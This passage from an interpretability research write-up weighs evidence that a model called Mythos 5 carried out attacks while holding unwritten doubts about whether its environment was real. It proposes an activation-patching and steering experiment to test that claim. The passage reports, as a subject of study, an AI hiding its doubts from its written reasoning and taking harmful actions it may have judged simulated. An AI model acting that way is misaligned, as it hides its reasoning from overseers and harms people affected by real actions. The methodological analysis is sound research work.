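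The private-note result, the T-lens and the NLA descriptions all suggest that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but the evidence is weak. Each has an innocent explanation, and together they are still weak evidence if the same realistic text in the context could have caused all three.

Neither investigation supports the claim that a particular mechanism inside Mythos 5 caused the attacks. The investigators changed only the text in a model's context or its training. They read activations but reported no patching, ablation or steering. "Biased reasoning" could involve a few attention heads, thousands of neurons across many layers, or different components in each incident.

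Researchers could test the claim about hidden doubt by changing the model's activations. They would first need a direction for "my environment is real", taken from matched pairs of harmless tasks where the model had good reason to think its environment was real in one task and simulated in the other. Both tasks in a pair should be equally realistic in style, so that the direction doesn't just track realistic text. The researchers would fix the direction's label before looking at the incident.

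They would then take the 44 actions where the NLA indicated that something was real, and replace the activation's component along this direction with its value from a matched run in an actual simulation. They would do this at the tokens where the model calls its environment simulated, and also at every later token, because otherwise the model could recover the information from its tool results.

If the model was using a doubt, removing the direction that represents it should change the model's output. For example, the share of private answers that acknowledged possible harm should fall from 27% toward zero, while removing random directions or a direction for realistic-looking text should leave it about the same. Strengthening the doubt direction should make the model more likely to voice its doubt and, with enough strengthening, to stop, as it did when given the unambiguous statement. If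 neither change had any effect, and the direction had passed a check on other tasks, the NLA was probably responding to the realism of the web pages instead.
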